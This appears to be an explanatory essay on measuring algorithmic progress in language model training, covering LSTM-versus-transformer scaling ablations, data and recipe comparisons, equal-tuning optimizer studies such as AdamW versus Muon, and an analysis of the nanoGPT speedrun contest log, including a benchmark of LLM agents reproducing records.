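The figures for 2023 require a much longer extrapolation. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the figures assume that the curves hold over almost five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less favorable way of varying the slopes gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer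 and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total.

Epoch AI adds that the slopes could change at larger scales, so a difference found in small models might narrow or widen. Epoch AI and Forethought both quote totals above 20,000, but these are not comparable with the 3,360 because they come from an earlier version of the paper and are for a larger amount of compute.

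The baseline could also be too weak, since it was an LSTM with a single layer and the transformer had many. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by training LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size and improved more slowly with compute. They also removed dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, because this lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a small test. But they didn't test later variants of the LSTM, and they acknowledge that better hyperparameters might reduce the gap or change the slope. Hardly anyone has put the years of work into scaling LSTMs that researchers have put into scaling transformers.

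The experiments probably also understate the transformer's advantage because every model trained on passages of only 128 tokens, while current models handle many thousands. A transformer's direct access to earlier text is probably more useful in long passages. Byrnes lists inventions that made long inputs practical as a separate kind of progress, which he considers very important but has found no way to quantify.

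The assumption about mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to compare them with ordinary transformers. They first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for each type, because mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute, and the team's formula predicted that a model using about 3 percent of its experts at a time would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary transformer at 10²² FLOPs.

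As a test, Tian and colleagues trained such a model on a trillion pieces of text. It used 0.85 billion weights for each piece and slightly outperformed an ordinary model that used 6.1 billion. If Gundlach and colleagues had used a factor of 7 instead of 2, their total would have been about 11,800, roughly half the historical estimate. But the Ling design dates from 2025 and the historical estimate ends in 2023, so the higher factor doesn't simply explain why their total fell below that estimate.

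A commenter on Byrnes's essay had a more basic doubt about using these results to explain the historical estimate. Ho and colleagues' method is meant to separate the effect of date from that of compute, so it should show no progress after 2018 if transformers had not improved. The commenter conceded that the two effects are hard to separate in practice, because compute rose over time. Scale dependence means that one old invention could have produced much of the trend, but the historical data are too noisy to establish that it did.

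### The contribution of data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on samples of the same dataset, so their experiments provide no evidence about better data. They cite a September 2026 experiment that compares data and training recipes directly. The experimenters chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe here means everything about the model and its training except the data and the amount of compute. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a program had filtered for useful text.

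The researchers trained the models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing loss would have been unfair, because a model tends to predict text best when that text resembles its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and changing the recipe improved them as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

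The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a single budget. The sum of one number for each recipe and one for each dataset accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, so better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones. The gains in compute overlapped, as they had in the ablations. When the experimenters changed recipe and data together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44-fold.

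These figures have several weaknesses:

- Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, although the main comparisons used at least three.
- The experimenters tuned mainly the learning rate, and they think their stated margins of error for the recipes are too narrow.
- The tests favor English web text. The Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than the older OpenWebText.
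- Many changes to recipes were meant to keep very large training runs stable or affordable, so they would bring little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

Epoch AI reports an earlier argument for the importance of data, based on developers' spending and their move away from raw web text. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Comparisons between models also support the argument. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better after training on more, and more relevant, text. These examples show that data matters, but can't establish how much of the gain it caused. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

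The gain from filtering data can also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models trained on images and captions, found that the advantage of a filtered dataset shrank as compute increased. The filter kept only about a tenth of the data, so longer training meant repeating the same examples dozens of times, and eventually training on all the data worked better.

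Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million pieces of web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time on each version. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million weights or more did best on the unfiltered text once they had trained long enough. These models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because the words in a document still show which topics belong together.

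The largest models are still far from this reversal. Mohri and colleagues predict that a pool of 240 trillion pieces of web text could become better than a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, at least a thousand times the 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs that Forethought gives for current training. Before then, the gain from filtering should shrink while the gain from scale-dependent recipes grows, so the 12.0 and 3.7 measured at 10¹⁹ FLOPs are probably a poor guide to the largest models. Neither experiment tested text that developers buy from experts or generate with other models, which adds new material instead of selecting from existing text.

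### Frequent multipliers or a few large ones

People inside AI companies describe more frequent gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the field constantly finds new "compute multipliers". These resemble compute-equivalent gains, but Amodei measured the saving in money, so they also include more efficient use of the same hardware. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2 and occasionally very large ones of about 10. In 2020 his team had estimated a gain of 1.68-fold a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold.

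Byrnes doubts that algorithms can have improved so much. He is open about being an outsider who has never trained a language model, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He divides progress into five categories:

- **Changes to the learning algorithm**, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he puts their total effect since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.
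- **Methods that make long inputs practical**, which he can't quantify.
- **Engineering for particular hardware**, such as faster code and less precise arithmetic.
- **Better data**, including text from experts and from stronger models.
- **New kinds of training and use**, such as reasoning, which improve models in ways that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture.

His tenfold limit is a rough estimate. He multiplies factors of about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer techniques that they did not cover. Tian and colleagues found a higher factor for mixture-of-experts designs, which would raise the limit.

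Byrnes argues mainly that engineering gains have a ceiling. A chip can't do more than 100 percent of its possible work, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Engineers must also keep solving new problems as they connect more chips, or efficiency will fall. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, expands, falls to 40 percent and then recovers to 60. Its engineers could reasonably report a multiplier of 1.5, but the company is no more efficient than before. Anyone who multiplied this gain by the growth in compute would count the same progress twice. Published figures collected by one of his commenters fit this account. They show large training runs using 30 percent of capacity in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and about 40 percent in 2024.

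As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open project for training a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. His breakdown is consistent with the September 2026 experiment, in which data also contributed more than recipes at this scale.

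Part of the disagreement may come from a misreading. Byrnes takes Amodei's multipliers to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he does not believe. Several commenters reply that Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate, not the average for the whole period. Byrnes answers that easy improvements should have been more plentiful in the early years. But more researchers now work on the problem, so the rate could have risen even as improvements became harder to find.

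Overlap between the gains could explain more of it. Twelve improvements of 1.2 times each would make a system 8.9 times as efficient if their gains multiplied in full. In the comparison between LSTMs and modern transformers, only about two thirds of the predicted doublings appeared. With the same overlap, the twelve improvements would make the system about 4.3 times as efficient. A company could therefore report every test honestly and still overestimate its progress by multiplying the results. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

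Comparisons between published models can't resolve the dispute. The commenter who collected the capacity figures also compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its published design seemed to explain the advantage. The commenter took this as evidence of unpublished algorithmic improvements. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the result just as well.

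An AI company could provide much stronger evidence by retraining an old model. It could use its recipe and dataset from several years ago, train with about 10²³ FLOPs on current hardware, and then repeat the run with its current recipe, current data or both. Running the same comparison at several smaller compute budgets would show which gains grow with compute. If the new recipe alone improved the model as much as hundreds of times more compute would, Amodei's account would be closer to the truth. A factor of ten or less would favor Byrnes's account. The company would have to tune the old recipe as carefully as the new one and report FLOPs and cost separately, so that engineering gains were not counted as better algorithms.

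## Comparisons in which every method is tuned equally

An old method can look worse than it is when nobody has tuned it as carefully as its replacement. The inventor of a new method tries many settings during development, then compares the best version with an existing method that still uses settings from an earlier paper. Part of the new method's lead comes from the extra tuning, but the comparison makes all of it look like a result of the invention.

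Tuning one method slightly worse than another can distort the comparison, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the exponent linking loss to compute can be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent in estimated compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05). A poorly chosen learning rate for the old method could therefore make the new one look like a substantial advance.

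### Retuned LSTMs in 2017

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM with two newer designs that had beaten it in published tests. One was the recurrent highway network, which applies several steps of processing to each word. An automated search had picked the other, known as NAS, from thousands of candidates. The researchers gave each design the same number of weights and used Vizier, Google's hyperparameter search program, to choose the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings. Each search took thousands of training runs.

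They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better. These are the results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights:

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, moved from last place to first. The researchers retrained the best models with different random seeds and found that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead was probably not due to chance. They think the highway network improved least because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly.

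On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, inherited settings changed the ranking of the methods. An LSTM with the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, slightly worse than the tuned highway network at 75.6 and much worse than the tuned NAS model at 69.8. With settings chosen for Wikitext-2, the same kind of LSTM reached 65.9 and beat both.

The designs were almost tied on a third, larger dataset, so the experiment doesn't establish that the LSTM was the best of the three. It also doesn't imply that the gains from every new design are illusory. In Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, LSTMs also had their own learning rates, and the transformer still outperformed them by a margin that grew with compute.

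### What AdamW and Muon do differently

A larger study of the same problem concerns optimizers. An optimizer works from the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. At each step it updates the weight w as follows:

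w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients are usually small. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly, and λ sets its strength.

Muon does not treat each weight separately. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and Muon keeps a running average M of that matrix's gradient. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ lists how strong each one is. Muon discards the strengths:

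W ← W − η × UVᵀ

If one direction in M is 100 times as strong as another, the stronger one may still dominate AdamW's step, but Muon moves equally far in both. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which takes less compute than calculating it exactly. Developers still use an optimizer like AdamW for the model's input and output layers.

### How Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers

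Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW against ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They trained transformers with 0.13, 0.3, 0.52 and 1.2 billion weights on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of about 20 tokens per weight.

For each optimizer, the team started with settings close to those in its original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They trained one model for each value on a list, holding everything else fixed, and kept the best value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They then moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no change helped. For AdamW on the smallest model, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263, and no later change made a significant difference. This procedure can miss settings that help only in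 combination.

Such a search took too much compute to repeat in every case. After six full searches, the team retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values seemed to change with scale. For the largest models, they predicted good settings from curves fitted to the earlier results. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

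The speed-up is the estimated amount of data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used. With the model size fixed, this ratio is nearly a compute-equivalent gain. It leaves out the extra computation that matrix methods do at each step, which earlier studies had kept below 10 percent.

### Why the claimed speed-ups shrank

Most of the earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. The largest speed-up Wen and colleagues measured over a well-tuned AdamW was about 1.4 times, for models with 130 million weights. At 1.2 billion weights, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest optimizers at small scale, including Muon and Soap, all used matrix operations.

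Much of the difference came from the learning rate used for AdamW. Several research groups had used an AdamW baseline based on the recipe for GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning that learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights, a gain as large as many groups had claimed for a new optimizer. The first version of the paper on Mars, one of these optimizers, had even reported that AdamW did much better at a learning rate of 0.003.

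The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data. This probably made high learning rates unstable, so their search settled on a low one. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion weights. By contrast, Soap's inventors tuned their baseline separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times. Wen and colleagues measured a slightly smaller speed-up, 1.2 to 1.3 times, on their middle-sized models.

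Giving every optimizer identical settings would still have made the comparison unfair, because the best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. In one test, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over Mars.

Rankings of optimizers can also change before training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as it falls. Some settings lower the loss quickly at first but level off sooner. A researcher who compares two half-finished runs may therefore choose the optimizer that would have finished with the higher loss.

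### Whether the advantage really shrinks with size

The final losses at 1.2 billion weights show how little separates the optimizers:

| Data, relative to Chinchilla | AdamW | Muon | Soap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.905 | 2.886 | 2.940 |
| 2× | 2.836 | 2.827 | 2.829 |
| 4× | 2.787 | 2.780 | 2.783 |
| 8× | 2.752 | 2.748 | 2.749 |

With the most data, Muon's loss was 0.004 lower than AdamW's. Doubling the data from 4× to 8× lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035, so Muon's lead was roughly a tenth of the gain from that doubling. Muon's lower loss did not produce better scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, where AdamW averaged 67.15 percent and Muon 66.98.

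Tuning errors could explain differences this small. The team had treated a hyperparameter as stable across scales if a single value kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best in every setting, a tolerance larger than Muon's final lead. Under this rule, they adjusted four of AdamW's hyperparameters as models grew but only one of Muon's, the learning rate. Soap's poor result with the least data, from a single run at predicted settings, also suggests that the predictions sometimes failed.

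Qiu and colleagues suspected that such errors explained the shrinking advantage. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to a model's width and depth, so that each step would change a layer's output by about the same amount at every size. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Their advantage quickly disappeared as models grew if the rules were wrong.

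*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the original study's lead author, traces the problem to weight decay. Because modern transformers use normalization, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant has little effect on the output, which depends mainly on the matrix's direction. The same step turns a large matrix less than a small one, so by shrinking the matrix, weight decay indirectly controls how fast its direction changes. The paper's method, Hyperball, keeps the size of each matrix fixed so that the learning rate controls the turning directly. At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon was again about 10 percent faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster, and its lead grew with longer training.

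The original study's 1.1 is therefore better evidence about Muon with a particular way of scaling its settings than about matrix methods in general. Its curves also predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. In the later study, Muon with Hyperball beat AdamW by 0.04 at 8 billion weights, but the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand, so that comparison could have the flaw that the original study exposed. Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. The developers' choice suggests that they found Muon useful, but it doesn't show how large the gain was.

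An equal-tuning study at these sizes can detect some scale-dependent innovations. Compute grew about 85-fold from the smallest model to the largest, at a fixed ratio of data to weights. Under the formula in the previous section, the efficiency of a method with an exponent ratio of 0.8 would have grown 2.4-fold relative to AdamW over that range. But a method that overtakes AdamW only in much larger models would have looked like a failure.

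### How much tuning is equal

Fair comparisons also depend on how much tuning each method gets. AlgoPerf, an open competition for training algorithms, fixed the amount of tuning in advance. Entrants supplied one range of hyperparameters for all eight tasks, which included image recognition, speech and translation. The organizers tried five settings from that range and used the fastest successful run. They repeated this five times and took the median.

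*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Shampoo won the competition. It trained about 28 percent faster on average than the organizers' tuned baseline, a variant of AdamW. The runtimes for individual tasks suggest that this means 28 percent less time, or a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The average is rough because the organizers had to assign a time to runs that missed their target. Still, the competition measured actual time on varied tasks and, like the optimizer studies, found a modest advantage for a matrix method.

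In a second contest, which counted all tuning as training time, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8 percent. A method can therefore be better with plenty of tuning and worse with little. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports this for Muon on small language and image models. Muon won every comparison on equal data, but with only one randomly chosen setting, it was expected to fall 13.7 percent short of the best result, compared with 7.5 percent for AdamW. On the language models, AdamW also won on measured time, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time.

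The choice of measure can also reverse the result. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes models with 60 million weights trained on general text and then on mathematics. Muon always reached the lower loss in the first stage, but with enough data in that stage, the AdamW models had a better balance between learning mathematics and forgetting what they had learned before. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for models with 1.2 billion weights. After the largest amount of initial training, models trained with Muon throughout scored higher than those trained with AdamW throughout on all four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The two experiments differ in model size and in what they measured, so they don't settle which optimizer produces the better model for further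 training.

Unequal tuning can also favor the old method. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) tests a successor to Muon on the training recipes from an open speed contest. Contestants had optimized the later recipes heavily around Muon, so a new optimizer with only a few retuned settings was at a disadvantage. Researchers who test a new method this way could discard a real improvement.

### When tuning alone produces a large gain

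Some reported jumps come from overdue tuning, but they still save compute for anyone who was using the poor settings. A laboratory that trained small models with AdamW at the GPT-3 learning rate could have halved its compute by switching to a well-tuned new optimizer, though correcting the learning rate would have saved about as much. Historical estimates would count either change as algorithmic progress because they compare models as developers trained them. Comparing equally tuned methods therefore changes the explanation of past gains more than their total.

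Plain tuning can also produce a large gain when a baseline has been neglected. Tuning one learning rate improved efficiency more than replacing a well-tuned AdamW with any of the ten alternatives. Researchers had copied the old value from one paper to the next, and a careful search of a few settings exposed the mistake. The gain can come only once, since later searches start from the corrected value. The Chinchilla correction was a similar case that took more compute.

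## The log of an open contest: the nanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, one of the developers of Muon, started a public contest in 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Official times are measured on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the code, but not the stream of text the model reads. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, with a p-value below 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

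Contestants publish the code behind each record, which makes the contest unusually good evidence about the size of individual improvements. The chips, data and target stay the same, whereas published models differ in all three. Each entry has to beat a recipe that rivals have already tuned, so a new method can't look good for long just because the baseline was poorly tuned. Contestants measure each change on top of all the earlier ones, so multiplying the gains gives the total speedup, though the size of each gain depends on which changes came before it.

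### A few large steps and many small ones

In an April 2026 note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The first record is the baseline, so there were 76 improvements. If they had been equal, each would have made training about 4.6 percent faster.

The actual steps were very unequal. These are the five largest among the first 20:

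| Record | Date | Change | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the architecture and starting weights | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections between layers and two smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
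| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |

These five steps made training five times as fast, which is 47 percent of the contest's progress up to March 2026, measured in doublings. The first 20 steps averaged about 15 percent each, with a median of 9 percent. The next 56 averaged 1.3 percent.

Late in the contest, even a big step was small compared with the early ones. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported a saving of 5.6 seconds, mostly from a table that gives the model a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring pieces of text. The record time can only fall, and it stood at 86 seconds two months later, so this step was a speed-up of at most 7 percent.

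Tuning contributed to one of the largest gains, but the log doesn't show how much. Record 2 combined a better learning rate with rotary position encoding. Judging by the ablation and equal-tuning experiments, either change could explain the whole gain. Later records that came from changing a single setting brought much smaller gains. Halving the cap on the model's output scores made training 5 percent faster, and reducing the batch size made it 2 percent faster.

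The number and size of the steps also depend on how contestants group their changes into submissions. Record 20 contained five changes by six people and cut the time by 5 percent. If they had submitted the changes separately, the log would show more steps, and they would be smaller.

### Where the ideas came from

METR's researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to go through the code changes and classify each record by the origin and depth of its main idea. Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas, which needed significant modification, made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, slightly more than the total speedup because of rounding. Imported ideas therefore account for about 55 percent of the doublings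 in speed, and inventions for about 14 percent.

The depth of an idea had little to do with how much time it saved. METR attributes a speed-up of roughly 21-fold to shallow and moderate ideas, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. FlexAttention, for example, cut training time by 30 percent, though the contestant mainly had to switch to a function that the developers of the PyTorch library had just released.

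By METR's classification, only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Inventions together made training 1.6 times as fast. Muon contributed a factor of 1.26, and the nineteen or so later inventions contributed a combined factor of about 1.27. That is a little over 1 percent each, about the same as the average late record. Inventions became more common when the easy imports ran out, but progress continued in small steps.

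The labels are open to dispute. Jordan credits a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with the kind of matrix calculation that Muon uses, and says many other details came from an earlier speed contest on small images. If METR had classified Muon as adapted, the total for inventions would have been 1.27 instead of 1.6.

### Pauses and bursts

Progress was uneven. After record 2, nobody set a new one for almost four months. Contestants then cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 5.03 between 4 October and 19 November 2024, a 6.2-fold speed-up. By late January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, and the speed had doubled about every two months on average since the contest began.

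Progress then almost stopped, with the record staying near three minutes until July 2025, and at least one observer concluded that the contest had reached its limit. Over the next three months, many small improvements, rather than a single breakthrough, cut the record to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by the person behind most of these improvements, lists 16 changes that each saved an estimated half a second to four seconds.

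The contributor was a hobbyist who had studied language models for about six months outside a job unrelated to AI. They advise testing many plausible ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which will work. They also recommend starting by closely studying the model's behaviour, because contestants who apply published papers tend to test the same ideas as everyone else. For instance, they examined how the model completed a repeated web address and found that it could use a longer stretch of earlier text once training had finished.

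Between July 2025 and March 2026, the speed took about eight months to double, four times as long as in the first phase. The slowdown is clear, but its cause is harder to establish. Easy improvements had become scarcer, but the pace also depended on how many people were competing and what they tried, and one energetic newcomer could change it. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the available ideas had run out, as the burst of late 2024 is that the difficulty of machine learning had suddenly changed.

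### A second analysis of the same log

Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, analysed the contest separately in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He asked Claude to assign each record to one main category, checked a sample of the results, and found that changes to the architecture contributed most. METR also found that architecture dominated the early records, while attention, parallel computing, optimizers and low-level code became more important later. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both used versions of Claude to classify the records.

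Gundlach also had language models estimate the FLOPs that each record used. Almost all the saving in time came from doing less computation. Everything else, such as faster code and less precise arithmetic, made training only about 1.1 times as fast over the whole contest.

A simpler calculation gives the same result for the early records. In Jordan's figures, training text fell from 10 billion pieces to 0.73 billion while the time fell from 45 minutes to 3. The model needed 13.7 times less text and trained 15 times as fast. If the computation per piece stayed about the same, that leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else.

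This small factor seems to conflict with the log, where spreading Muon's calculations across the chips, upgrading PyTorch and using less precise numbers together made training 1.33 times as fast. But 1.1 is most likely a net figure. Algorithmic changes, such as Muon itself and extra connections between layers, reduced the amount of text the model needed but made each step slower, which offset some of the engineering gains.

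Gundlach's rate of about 1.6-fold a year spreads a gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, but the same gain over the contest's 22 months is more than sixfold a year. The slower rate makes sense if we treat the starting code as a 2019 model that contestants brought up to date. The large share of imported ideas supports this reading, since the contestants' rapid early gains came mostly from adopting what other researchers already knew.

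Even the slower rate, 1.6-fold a year, is faster than the ablation experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues imply. At that rate, efficiency would have grown almost sevenfold between 2019 and 2023, while the experiments imply 2.85-fold growth for the same period and scale. He suggests that some contest tricks work only on this model and that the experiments probably missed some real innovations.

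### Why improvements became so small

Records don't show the failed attempts that preceded them. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), which covers a submission from May 2026, is a rare account that describes the ideas that failed as well as the one that worked. Three Yale students tried a couple of dozen approaches and cut the time from 81.8 seconds to 81.2, or 0.7 percent. They first tested each idea with one run, which eliminated about a third of them, and then usually ran the rest eight times.

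Most failures had one of a few causes:

- **Well-tuned competitors.** New learning-rate schedules had to beat one that contestants had adjusted by hand for months.
- **Freedom the model didn't need.** When the students let the model learn how sharply each part of its attention should focus, training returned every value to about 1.0 within 200 steps.
- **Costs elsewhere.** Starting with short passages made each step faster, but every change of length forced the software to prepare its code again, which took longer than the students had saved.
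- **Too little time.** Several new optimizers keep slow-moving averages. One of these averages covers tens of thousands of steps, but the whole run lasted about 1,500.

The successful idea added something to the model without replacing a tuned part. A transformer's attention gathers information from earlier text, but its output also contains some information about the current piece of text, which the model already has. The students subtracted this redundant information. A version with a fixed subtraction strength narrowly missed the target loss. They then let the model learn a separate strength for each attention head, starting from zero, and extended the change from three layers to six.

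This lowered the loss enough to cut training by 30 steps. That would have saved 1.64 seconds on the students' development machine, but the extra calculation used up about two thirds of that. The students conclude that a replacement must beat a carefully tuned component, while an addition only has to help. One successful entry can't establish this as a general rule, but the rule would plausibly explain why gains shrink as a recipe improves.

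Gains this small are also hard to measure. An earlier record took 85.9 seconds on another rented machine with the same type of chip, about 5 percent longer than the official 81.8 seconds for the record the students set out to beat. The students attribute this gap, which is several times the size of their improvement, mostly to differences in hardware setup. Detecting a gain this small requires repeated runs of both versions on one machine.

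### What might transfer to larger models

Some speedups depend on the contest's hardware. According to the 2025 account, the model trained faster with 56 or 72 adjustable scaling factors than with 64, probably because of how the eight chips read these numbers from memory. A developer with different hardware would gain nothing from this change.

Other improvements have transferred at least partly. In October 2024 Jordan enlarged the then-current recipe to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's version had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Cost and speed are different measures, but Gundlach's comparison of training curves also shows slightly larger gains on small models. Muon is now used in much larger models too, and Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that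 many improvements to nanochat originated in the speedrun.

Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. Gundlach also mentions the possibility that some settings help only at one particular size. Their gains would disappear when the model changes, rather than growing or shrinking steadily with compute.

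The contest is particularly bad at detecting scale-dependent innovations because its target is fixed. Each faster algorithm trains with less compute than the one before, while commercial developers train with more every year. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, record 21 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used in current frontier training. A method whose advantage appears only in long runs would fail here, as the students' slow-moving optimizers did. Gundlach found no clear case of strong scale dependence in the log, but we would expect that result from this design whether or not such innovations were available.

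### Agents in the contest

Because the code and times are public, researchers have also used the contest to test language-model agents. Early results were poor. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the next. Its score was the share of the human improvement it recovered:

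share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − next record)

If the record went from 12.0 minutes to 10.8, an agent that reached 11.4 would score one half.

The researchers tested four models from early 2025. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini got the best result, about 46 percent, when it was given pseudocode, a written description and a short paper explaining what to change. The agents therefore had trouble both finding ideas and implementing them. They also failed to build on their own progress. When o3-mini had to start from its own earlier code, it recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second and none of the third.

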